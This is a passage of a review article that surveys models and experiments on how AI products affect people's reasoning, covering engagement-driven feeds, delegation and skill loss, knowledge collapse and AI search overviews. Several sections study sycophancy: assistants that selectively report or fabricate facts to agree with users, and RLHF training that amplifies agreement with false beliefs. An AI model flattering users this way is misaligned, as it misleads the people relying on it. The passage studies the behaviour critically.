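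Platforms can also learn from interruptions. A suggested break gives users a chance to reflect on whether to continue, so it has little effect on those who still want to stay. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably staying against their better judgement. OpenAI could interpret responses to ChatGPT's break reminders this way. Autoplay does the opposite by removing a chance to stop and reflect. If switching it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

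These checks rely on the model's assumptions about users, some of which are doubtful. The reflective self must be able to predict, at least on average, how far a session will overrun. People who underestimate this will keep visiting even when the visits leave them worse off. The model also treats users as static, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit formation may play a major role in overconsumption. If it does, frequent return visits are weaker evidence that users benefit. Even without habits, a return visit shows only that the user expects the net value not to be negative, and when the platform maximises engagement, that value is zero.

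Users can also resist what the software offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a later model with two selves, in which the reflective self tries to train the algorithm by refusing to engage. For example, a person may want calm music while working but listen for longer when livelier songs play, so autoplay learns to play them. The listener can teach it to stop by skipping those songs often enough, but gives up any enjoyment they would have brought. In effect, the platform's objective makes the user do the work of correcting the algorithm.

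The model explains how a platform's objective can override people's judgement about their own time, but it doesn't measure reasoning or show whether their judgement about anything else gets worse. A user whose reflective self decides when to stop may be watching football highlights, while a series of lectures that is hard to stop watching could teach someone a great deal.

### How approval becomes agreement

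Developers of chat assistants also learn from what people favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of replies. Developers fit a reward score r that predicts those choices, then train the model to earn higher scores without straying too far from its starting point. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

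Suppose a homeowner wrongly states that a longer loan always costs less overall, and the model agrees 30% of the time before this stage. If agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections and β is 2, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before, the same training would raise that to just under 3%. The training does the most damage on questions where the model already gave both answers fairly often.

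In general, a model's agreement with a false belief increases when, among the answers it would already give, those that agree tend to have a higher weight e^(βr). Where the reward comes from human comparisons, bias in the raters' choices can produce this difference. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in weight were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop it from increasing. Their analysis describes how user feedback could have had the effect OpenAI suspected in the GPT-4o update, but doesn't show that it did.

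### A flattering assistant and a perfect reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why some people have become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases. To see whether this could happen without bad reasoning, the researchers modelled the user as an *ideal Bayesian*, someone who revises each belief by exactly the amount that the evidence warrants, given what they assume about its source.

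Their example is whether vaccines are safe, but any yes-or-no question will do. Suppose the homeowner wants to know whether the 30-year loan is a good deal, and it is not. They begin at 50%, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The homeowner voices an opinion, in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that the loan is good will say so 70% of the time.
2. The assistant privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
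3. The assistant reports one fact. With probability π it flatters, which means that it gives whichever report best supports the opinion it has just heard, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks one of the facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. The homeowner updates their belief, assuming that the assistant is impartial.

The assistant supports whatever the homeowner said last, without trying to persuade them of anything in particular. Yet each report multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5, so one favourable report takes the homeowner from 50% to 60% sure that the loan is good, and a second to 69%. They are then more likely to voice that opinion in the next round and hear support for it. Once the reports in one direction outnumber those in the other by twelve, the homeowner is 99% confident.

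Chandra and colleagues define a *catastrophic delusional spiral* as the user reaching 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. With an impartial assistant, a spiral happens only through bad luck, and the chance is below 1% with these settings. With an assistant that always flatters, it happens half the time, because the outcome depends on which opinion the user voices first. Spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial assistant even when the assistant flattered in only one round out of ten. An assistant that made up reports at random also caused spirals, but fewer, because the made-up reports didn't depend on what the user had said.

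Restricting the assistant to true statements lowers the rate but doesn't remove the problem. A fact picked at random supports the false view 40% of the time, but an assistant that can choose between two facts will find at least one that supports it 64% of the time. Evidence that should lead the homeowner towards the truth now leads them away from it, although every statement is accurate. The model uses two facts for convenience. With five, the assistant would find a supporting one 92% of the time, and a web search returns far more than five.

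### When the user knows the assistant may be agreeing

One remedy is to warn people that an assistant may flatter them. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how a flattering assistant chooses its reports but not how often it flatters. In each round, the user estimates both the truth and the rate of flattery. If the reports keep matching the user's own opinions, the user infers that the assistant is flattering and gives its reports less weight.

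The warning helps a great deal. PPC Land reports that the chart for naive users has an axis that runs to 60%, while the one for informed users stops at 1.5%. The rate for informed users still exceeded the impartial baseline when the assistant flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, because an assistant that flatters only sometimes stays credible enough to mislead. The rate declined when the assistant flattered in more than 60% of rounds, because constant flattery is easy to spot.

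Combining the warning with the restriction to true statements did not return the rate to the baseline either. Among informed users, the truthful flatterer was more effective than the fabricating one, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that warnings will probably not eliminate the problem, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The caution is fair, but the simulated percentages shouldn't be applied to real populations. The researchers chose the simulation's settings arbitrarily, within plausible limits, and say that different ones would change the overall rates but not the pattern. With 10,000 simulations, even a very small increase is statistically significant. Real users are unlikely to know the assistant's strategy exactly, so a real warning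 would presumably do less than the simulated one.

Flattery also harms the informed user. They learn to ignore an assistant that nearly always flatters, so their estimate of whether the loan is a good deal stays near 50%. They avoid a false belief but never find out the truth.

In the model, the user is assumed to reason perfectly in every round. They can still acquire bad beliefs from the assistant, so this harm is distinct from becoming worse at reasoning, though the two are easy to confuse.

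The user lacks another source. In the version of the model where the assistant is truthful but always flatters, a homeowner who is already convinced of the wrong answer would need about 1.4 impartial outside facts for every reply just to stop drifting further from the truth. This figure is derived from the model's own probabilities, and it falls quickly if the assistant flatters less often. Of the four measures of independent thinking, the model is most relevant to the range of sources consulted.

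### Checking the assumptions against people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) built and tested a closely related model. Their assistant draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis instead of from the world. They prove that a population of ideal Bayesians would, on average, make no progress toward the truth, while each individual became increasingly confident.

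In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two", but the rule was that all three numbers are even. An AI agent gave them more examples over three rounds. When it gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With GPT-5.1 given no special instructions, 5.9% did, similar to the 8.4% for an agent told to confirm people's guesses. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale with uninstructed GPT-5.1 and fell by 57 with the random sets. That fall was reasonable, since most of those people were still wrong.

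This fits the truthful flatterer well, because the examples that misled people were valid. But the task was an abstract puzzle in which the only useful help was an example that contradicted the person's hypothesis. The stakes were also low, and 16% of people in the random condition dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants a much wider range of problems, 30 in all, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Each person did ten, said which way they were leaning, and then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet the chat moved people away from their initial leanings and brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard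 deviations. On problems with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The effect on leanings was weaker when the AI was instructed to flatter more, but even then people ended up no more polarised than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

The result shows how much the Bayesian model depends on its assumption that each reply contains a single fact. Real replies contain several. If an assistant gives the homeowner five reasons to take the loan and three to refuse it, the selection is slanted, but the homeowner may never have thought of those three, which the simulated flatterer would have left out. The range that Chandra and colleagues consider realistic for π, 50% to 70%, may also be too high. It comes from a study by Fanous and colleagues of models changing their answers when users disagreed,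 and Batista and Griffiths note that the change went from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases.

However, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had short chats about unfamiliar problems, while the model's spirals develop over as many as 100 rounds on one question. The model may also leave out part of how real spirals happen. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and summarised what the user had said in 36.3%. Neither adds a fact about the world, so the simulated user, as an ideal Bayesian, should ignore both. If real users became more convinced anyway, the simulated user is a poor guide to how that happened.

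Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people want more flattery. Participants rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. A comparison with 54 other models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. These results are somewhat reassuring about assistants trained on approval, but they don't contradict Shapira and colleagues. As Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, existing models may already flatter people about as much as they like. Training on users' preferences would probably stop increasing flattery at roughly that point.

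## Models of people who hand tasks to AI

An assistant can leave people less able to think for themselves even when every answer it gives is honest and useful. In models of feeds that keep people scrolling and chatbots that flatter them, harm comes from content that people don't want or shouldn't trust. In a newer group of models, neither problem is present. The user wants a task done and the AI does it well, but the user is harmed by missing the practice of doing it themselves.

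### Skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces a steady stream of similar tasks. A trainee mortgage adviser who compares dozens of loans a week would fit. Two numbers describe the trainee. Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means flawless unaided work. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks that the trainee hands to the AI. Both change over time:

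change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the skill equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. The trainee learns only from the tasks they do themselves, and this term is larger when they are less skilled because they have more mistakes to learn from. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and the amount of skill there is to lose. Δ sets how strong forgetting is relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows all change in skill near 0 and 1, which keeps skill between those limits.

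In the delegation equation, (1 − θ)² is the average error in the trainee's own work, and (1 − θₐ)² is the average error in the AI's, where θₐ is the AI's skill. The trainee delegates more when the AI's error is smaller, which makes the bracket positive, and less when their own error is smaller. The constant κ sets how quickly they adjust, and p(1 − p) keeps delegation between 0 and 1. The trainee responds only to the quality of the finished work, which is also what a company tuning for task completion tries to improve, so neither takes the trainee's future skill into account.

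Suppose first that a supervisor fixes delegation, p, at 30%, and that Δ is 2. Learning and forgetting balance when skill equals (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), which is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. Skill settles there wherever the trainee starts. Without AI it would eventually reach 1, so delegation lowers skill by a limited and predictable amount.

In the next case, the trainee chooses how much to delegate, the AI's skill is 0.5 and κ is 3. The trainee starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. Their error is 0.36 and the AI's is 0.25, so they delegate more. Their skill also rises at first, because they still do most of the work themselves. It peaks at about 0.43, when they delegate roughly 40% of tasks. After that, they forget more than they learn, and the AI's advantage grows as their skill falls. Skill falls towards 0 and delegation rises towards 100%.

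A colleague with the same skill starts by delegating 20% of tasks. This share also rises at first, to about 25%, but the colleague learns fast enough to overtake the AI. Once their skill passes 0.5, their own work looks better than the AI's, so they delegate less, practise more and move towards a skill of 1.

The tipping point between these outcomes is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. Someone exactly at that point has no reason to change, because their work is as good as the AI's and their learning exactly offsets their forgetting. Almost any disturbance pushes them towards one extreme or the other. Fixed delegation has no tipping point because a drop in skill doesn't reduce the amount of practice the way it does when people adjust their delegation to the results they see.

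### Beginners and better AI

The tipping point sits on a boundary that separates people who end up skilled from people who end up dependent. Solving the equations numerically, with κ at 3 and Δ at 2, gives the share of tasks that someone can delegate at the start without ending up on the wrong side:

| Starting skill | Limit if the AI's skill is 0.5 | Limit if the AI's skill is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
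| 0.2 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 24% |

Beginners can delegate the least before they lose skill, because the AI outperforms them by the widest margin. That margin also gives them the strongest reason to delegate more, and they have the furthest to go before their own work looks better than the AI's. Experts can delegate more, but someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates 70% of their tasks to an AI of skill 0.5 will still lose their skill.

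A better AI lowers every limit in the table because it stays ahead of the learner for longer, so the learner keeps delegating for longer. It doesn't make anyone forget faster, since the AI's skill doesn't appear in the skill equation. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that, for anyone who delegates at all, some level of AI skill short of perfection is enough to make them dependent.

The damage also takes longer to show when the AI is better. At the start, the trainee who delegates 30% of tasks has an average error of 0.327, compared with 0.36 working alone, so an early comparison would favour delegating. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage always ends, at the latest when a learner without AI would have matched the AI's skill. Starting from a skill of 0.4, such a learner takes about 15 times as long to match an AI of skill 0.9 as to match one of skill 0.5. A one- or two-week launch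 test would probably end while delegation still looks like an improvement.

This result assumes that anyone who works alone for long enough becomes flawless and so overtakes any imperfect AI. Real people stop improving well short of that. If the AI is better than the trainee could ever become, delegating everything may produce better work indefinitely, even as the trainee's own ability disappears. The prediction that people lose unaided skill is therefore more reliable than the prediction that their output falls.

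Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their equations to data, and they present the model as a guide to patterns rather than sizes. To test it, they suggest recording which tasks people delegate and regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Two people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge over time. Trials in which people do worse once the tool is gone support the forgetting term, but they don't show that falling skill leads to more delegation.

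A possible remedy in the model is to make delegating each task take slightly more effort, such as an extra step in the product, so that the AI looks less attractive. In the example, a penalty of 0.11 per delegated task raises the AI's apparent error from 0.25 to 0.36, the same as the trainee's. The trainee, at a skill of 0.4, can then start by delegating up to 43% of tasks and still recover, so the one who began at 30% does.

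### Maps and satellite navigation

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, reaches a similar split with different equations. In his model, people start relying on a tool when it is available and their competence falls below a threshold. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent once the tool's availability passes about 38% of its maximum, while a well-trained person becomes dependent only at about 87%. Competence then returns only when availability drops far below the level at which it collapsed, so two people with the same access can end up one competent and the other dependent because of what they learned first.

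He adds transparency, a property that Huang and Vishnoi leave out, which he defines as the share of a tool's workings that a user can reconstruct mentally. A map is transparent because its user learns the layout of the area. Satellite navigation conceals how it chooses a route, so following it teaches little. In the model, a tool that is opaque enough erodes competence in everyone, including experts.

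By this standard, a mortgage calculator that shows each month's interest is more transparent than a chatbot that recommends a loan. But Krakauer places language models in both categories. Users who reconstruct and check an answer count as doing the work themselves, and only those who accept it uncritically lose competence. He also grades the evidence for each part of his model, rating it strong for the claim that unused skills fade but moderate and indirect for the claim that there are two stable states.

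### Assistance that replaces effort one for one

The learners in these models drift into delegation, but *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how hard to work. Output depends on the sum of a worker's effort and a contribution from skill and AI together. Each worker adds effort until the burden of another unit would exceed the value of what it produces. If a worker stops at a total of 10 units and skill supplies 4, the worker puts in 6. If an AI supplies another 3, the worker puts in only 3 and produces the same output with half the effort.

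Workers move between skill levels, rising faster when they put in more effort and falling back at a constant rate. Suppose there are only two levels, the chance of rising is proportional to effort, and workers fall back at the same rate that 3 units of effort would raise them. Without the AI, workers at the lower level rise twice as fast as those at the upper level fall, so two thirds of workers end up at the upper level. With the AI, the two rates are equal, so only half do.

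Aouad and colleagues prove that, for any number of rungs, more AI assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards. They acknowledge that this is because AI and effort are perfect substitutes in their model, so assistance "mechanically leads to effort reduction". The proof is therefore not evidence that AI replaces effort in practice. An assistant that made each hour of effort more productive might lead people to work harder, but the model excludes this possibility by assumption.

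In the model, average output can fall as AI assistance increases because fewer workers reach the higher skill levels, even though workers at each level produce at least as much as before. This happens only when skills fade quickly. With basic skills that people hardly ever lose, almost everyone eventually reaches the higher levels, and more assistance is unlikely to reduce output. Aouad and colleagues expect the problem mainly with new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library.

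They also study an AI that sometimes fails, with workers' skill held fixed. Workers choose how much effort to make before they know whether the AI's contribution will be good. If the AI gets better when it works but fails just as often, workers rely on it more and are less prepared when it fails, so average output can fall. If skill can also change and people differ in how well they respond to bad output, the population can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, because people with an early advantage make more effort and so extend it. Huang and Vishnoi find the same division through a different mechanism.

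### From one person to a society

A person who stops working things out may also stop contributing to what other people know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this side effect. Good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. For the homeowner considering a new mortgage, *general knowledge* covers how interest, fees and the length of a loan interact. *Context-specific knowledge* covers how long this homeowner will stay in the house and how much risk they can take. Each kind is more valuable to someone who also has the other. In the model, personal advice is worthless to someone who has no general knowledge to apply it with.

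Effort produces both private and general knowledge. A homeowner who works through the offer gets an answer about their own loan and also adds a little to general knowledge, perhaps by explaining the 30-year catch on a forum. They make the effort for the private answer. They ignore the public contribution when deciding how hard to think, because it is too small to benefit them noticeably. An AI agent that recommends a loan supplies the private answer without the public contribution.

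The community's stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely people understand a world that keeps changing. Each period, new contributions add to it and change makes part of it obsolete:

1/X next period = 1/(X + contributions) + drift

Suppose that general knowledge, X, is 10, drift is 0.05 and people contribute 10 units each period. The next period's X is then 1 / (1/20 + 0.05) = 10, so X stays the same. If everyone stops contributing, X falls to 6.7, then 5, then 4, and keeps falling. In the model, people cut back gradually. As general knowledge shrinks, working out their own situation becomes less worthwhile, so they make less effort and contribute less, which shrinks general knowledge further.

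Whether this spiral continues to zero depends on the *elasticity* of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. An elasticity of 4 means that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%, and a 10% fall reduces it by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that 4 is the critical value. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it leaves a stock that needs only a quarter as much effort to maintain, but it also lowers the reward for effort. If the elasticity is 4, effort also falls to a quarter. If it is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little to keep the stock from shrinking further.

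The AI's accuracy matters as well. There are three cases:

- If elasticity is below 4, knowledge never collapses completely at any finite level of accuracy, but a more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge.
- If elasticity is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a threshold, the outcome depends on history. A community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, and one that starts with too little loses it. A more accurate AI raises the amount needed.
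- If elasticity is above 4 and accuracy exceeds the threshold, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting point. This is what Acemoglu and colleagues call *knowledge collapse*.

In the collapsed state, the AI's personal recommendations are as accurate as ever, but people lack the understanding to use them. As a result, the AI's long-run benefit rises and then falls as its accuracy increases. With a modestly accurate AI, the improvement in decisions outweighs the harm from lost knowledge, but with a very accurate one, the harm is greater. Each person in the model is right to accept the help, but together they lose knowledge that none of them had a reason to protect.

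The model leaves out the decay of individual ability that concerns Huang and Vishnoi. Each generation acts once, and every person is equally capable. The amount of thinking people do declines, along with the stock of knowledge that depends on it. Evidence that a student did worse on a test after using AI therefore supports the assumption that AI replaces effort, but is only weak evidence about collapse.

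### A moratorium and an accuracy cap

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-stage policy for the case in which elasticity is above 4. In the first stage, a regulator suppresses the AI's personal recommendations so that people go back to working things out and rebuild general knowledge. In the second, the regulator allows the recommendations again but adds random noise to them, permanently capping their accuracy at the level that gives people the greatest long-run benefit. An AI that is less accurate than this needs no noise, and a community with plenty of general knowledge can skip the first stage. The first stage cannot restore general knowledge that has already fallen so far that it would vanish even without AI.

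Setting the cap would be harder in practice than in theory. As communities become very large, the best level of accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the collapse threshold, and that fraction is at least 80% where collapse is possible. A regulator aiming for the best level would therefore be aiming close to the threshold for collapse, the worst outcome, and nobody has measured the elasticity that determines where that threshold lies.

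*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) also describes political obstacles. No company wants to be the only one to make its product worse, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in an international cap. Accuracy is hard to define and to verify across borders. Kallel and El Louadi think rules for particular sectors are more realistic, since several professions already restrict how their members give advice. Random noise would also mean worse advice for a homeowner who has to make a decision this month. In the model, that loss is worthwhile because later generations gain from it.

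Both groups of researchers favor better sharing of what people learn. In the model, larger and better-connected communities always benefit people and make collapse less likely. The gains diminish quickly, though. The collapse threshold rises only with the logarithm of community size, so each tenfold increase in size raises it by about the same amount.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that trains on a population's beliefs and feeds a summary back to it. If the AI updates too quickly, it can't reliably improve learning across a wide range of conditions. Separate systems trained on local or topic-specific data can reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one question. A single assistant used by everyone may therefore be a poor substitute for many forums and professional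 networks.

### Other reasons to make an effort

In the knowledge-collapse model, people think only when they benefit from it. Kallel and El Louadi object that curiosity, professional norms and obligation also sustain effort. Even if an AI answers well, a physician keeps studying because of licensing, liability, reputation and interest in the work. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that compulsory medical training makes effort less responsive to incentives. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of their work, describes learning in such professions as "sticky", so that AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. The objection therefore limits where collapse could happen, but the mechanism still applies to tasks that no one supervises, including most household decisions.

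The same objection applies to the trainee adviser. Suppose the firm requires trainees to do at least 70% of their comparisons themselves. With an AI of skill 0.5, a trainee who delegates the full 30% still reaches a skill of about 0.54. Their own work is then better than the AI's, so they choose to delegate less. Any limit below a third works with this AI, but with an AI of skill 0.9, the limit would have to be about 5%. Norms can prevent dependence in the model, but as AI improves, they need to become much stricter and trainees gain more by breaking them.

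Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may put the effort they save into harder problems. If an engineer who no longer fixes routine bugs writes documentation instead, shared knowledge could grow. They regard this possibility as a test that could refute the theory. They also want researchers to measure elasticity by comparing public contributions, such as documentation and forum answers, as firms adopt AI at different times. Such estimates would be useful, but even a good one would not show directly whether a field had crossed the critical value of 4, because their elasticity describes how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the critical value concerns how effort responds to its reward.

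Another of their tests doesn't test the original theory. They say the theory predicts that AI advice will worsen in fields where collapse has begun, because the AI draws on the same shrinking knowledge. But in the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI's accuracy is fixed and doesn't fall when people know less. The advice becomes useless because people can't apply it, so decades of excellent AI advice wouldn't refute the theory.

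Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model also leaves out generations. Everyone in it belongs to one identical cohort that makes a single choice about effort. In human societies, older people pass on expertise they have built over decades, many of them for the sake of their dependants, apprentices or reputation. An AI that answers their own questions doesn't weaken those motives. Drawing on research into the evolutionary role of grandmothers, Robbins argues that even a small group of such people would remove the trap at zero.

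The mathematics supports this. In the numerical example, suppose that younger people contribute nothing and older experts contribute 1 unit each period, a tenth of the former total. General knowledge then settles at 4, which is 40% of its original level, instead of falling to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues get the same kind of result when they add an outside source of new knowledge.

But experts start as beginners, and in Huang and Vishnoi's model, beginners are the people most likely to end up without a skill because they delegate. If that happens, there will be fewer experienced people a generation later, and the protection that Robbins describes will run out. A practical suggestion that follows from the essay is for institutions to pay senior practitioners to audit AI answers and correct the record. This would preserve knowledge as long as someone is also training their successors.

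### Help that adds to effort

Kallel and El Louadi object that the model assumes AI produces no general knowledge of its own. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use, and note that an assistant might help a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report. The main version does make this assumption, but Acemoglu and colleagues also include an extension in which AI produces new knowledge without human effort, as it can in formal proof, where a computer can check the result. Total collapse then becomes impossible, but a more accurate personal adviser still reduces human effort and the final stock of knowledge. In another extension, AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge, and its overall effect depends on how quickly that improvement grows with accuracy.

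So far the most direct evidence on shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues in which activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. The theory predicts such a fall, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. Post counts also don't separate routine questions the site had already answered from new ones, whose loss would matter more.

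The models differ most from everyday use in how they treat the AI's help. Huang and Vishnoi normally assume that people learn nothing from tasks they delegate. In one variation, the learner studies the AI's answers and picks up some of its skill. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, someone who delegates everything to an AI of skill 0.5 ends up with a skill of 0.25 instead of 0. This makes delegation less harmful, but the two separate outcomes remain. In another variation, the AI's output depends partly on the learner's own skill, as it does when a good writer gives better instructions. This weakens the pull towards delegation, and if the output depended entirely on the learner's skill, the pull would vanish.

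In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a personal verdict discourages effort because it replaces the answer that effort would have produced, while general knowledge encourages effort because it makes people better at working out their own situation. An assistant could tell the homeowner to refuse the 30-year loan, or it could explain that a lower monthly payment may come with a higher total cost and leave them to check the offer. Only the verdict completes the task the homeowner asked for, so an assistant trained to complete tasks will tend to give it.

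## Field experiments on live search pages and feeds

An AI Overview resembles the ready-made verdict in the delegation models. Because it sits above an ordinary list of links, researchers can remove it and see what people do with the list alone. They can run similar comparisons on social media by changing the order of posts in a feed. In both cases, participants use their own searches or feeds, which isn't possible in laboratory tasks.

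### Search with the overview hidden

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Starting in January 2026, participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. For 396 people, the extension left Google unchanged. For 374, it deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they were probably not adjusting their behaviour to suit the researchers.

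Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 *organic* clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other sites) per search, while people whose overview was hidden made 0.61. The overview therefore cut clicks by about 38%. It also raised the share of *zero-click searches*, in which the user opens no outside result, from 54% to 72%. A later account by Agarwal and Sen revised the estimates to a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% relative rise in zero-click searches.

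Some searches returned no overview for the extension to hide, so the two groups should have clicked at about the same rate on them. They made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be chance.

Hiding the overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 when it was at the top of the page, but made no difference when it was lower down. Google chose the positions, however, so the searches with a lower overview may have been of a different kind. According to PPC Land, the revised analysis also found a clear effect for people seeking information, but no detectable effect for people looking for a particular website or trying to buy something. Those groups were smaller and their estimates noisier.

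These figures provide little evidence that people compare sources carefully when no overview appears. Even with the overview hidden, more than half of these searches ended without a visit to another site. Dividing total clicks by the number of searches with at least one click gives an average of about 1.3 links opened with the overview hidden and 1.4 with it shown. The overview therefore mostly affected whether people left Google at all. The first result lost the most clicks.

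Google says the remaining clicks are of higher quality because people are less likely to click straight back, according to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how often people left a site within seconds or how long they stayed, so the visits that overviews prevented were probably not just wasted ones. Google also argues that AI features lead people to ask more questions. Participants who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and those who didn't made about five fewer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of ten searches in either direction.

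Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews reduce visits to publishers without measurably improving the experience of searching. That fits the data, but people who never noticed a change had nothing to compare their experience with. An overview might save someone ten seconds on each of forty searches without affecting how they rate Google two weeks later. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the plan they registered before collecting data, listed clicks, scrolling, time on pages and attitudes as outcomes, but included no test of whether people came away with the right answer.

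Hiding the overview added 0.32 clicks per search for people above the median age of 37 and 0.18 for the rest. It added about 0.28 for people who felt comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 for those who felt less comfortable. Stated trust in AI made no clear difference. All participants used Chrome on a desktop computer and did online studies for pay, so the effect could differ on phones and among people who search less.

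The experiment gives strong evidence about how what appears on the screen affects what users do. It does not test how Google's objectives affect what appears on the screen, because the researchers removed a feature and left those objectives alone. The result would be the same whether Google had built the overview to keep people on its pages or to save them time.

### The group sent to AI Mode

Many participants in the third group, which was assigned to AI Mode, uninstalled the extension, and some installed a second one that forced Google to show plain results by adding a code to each search address. Agarwal and Sen counted both as dropping out. The AI Mode group lost far more people than the other two, so by the end it consisted of those who could tolerate AI Mode, and the groups were no longer comparable despite random assignment.

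The researchers therefore call these results exploratory. In the revised figures that PPC Land reports, the people who remained made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary Google group across all searches. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because a conversation in AI Mode can contain several questions and the researchers counted it as one search with all its clicks. This probably overstates clicks per question, so the real gap could be wider. But people who like getting answers from a chatbot may also be the least inclined to click, and their staying in the study would exaggerate the gap.

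Participants who had to use AI Mode in place of search rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale than the ordinary group did. The real gap is probably larger, since the most annoyed participants had probably left. Most people encounter AI Mode under less restrictive conditions, however. The homeowner might be glad to discuss a mortgage there and still want a plain list when looking for the bank's phone number.

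### Pew's browsing records and Google's objection

The best-known figures on AI overviews are older and observational. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who let software track them throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

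According to Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and said it had seen no significant drop in overall traffic to websites. Another criticism in the article is that some 66,000 searches are a tiny fraction of the roughly 500 billion that Google handles each month. This criticism is weak, because a sample's precision depends on how many people are in it and how researchers chose them, and hardly at all on the size of the population. The number of participants, 900, is a more serious limit, especially for comparisons between age groups.

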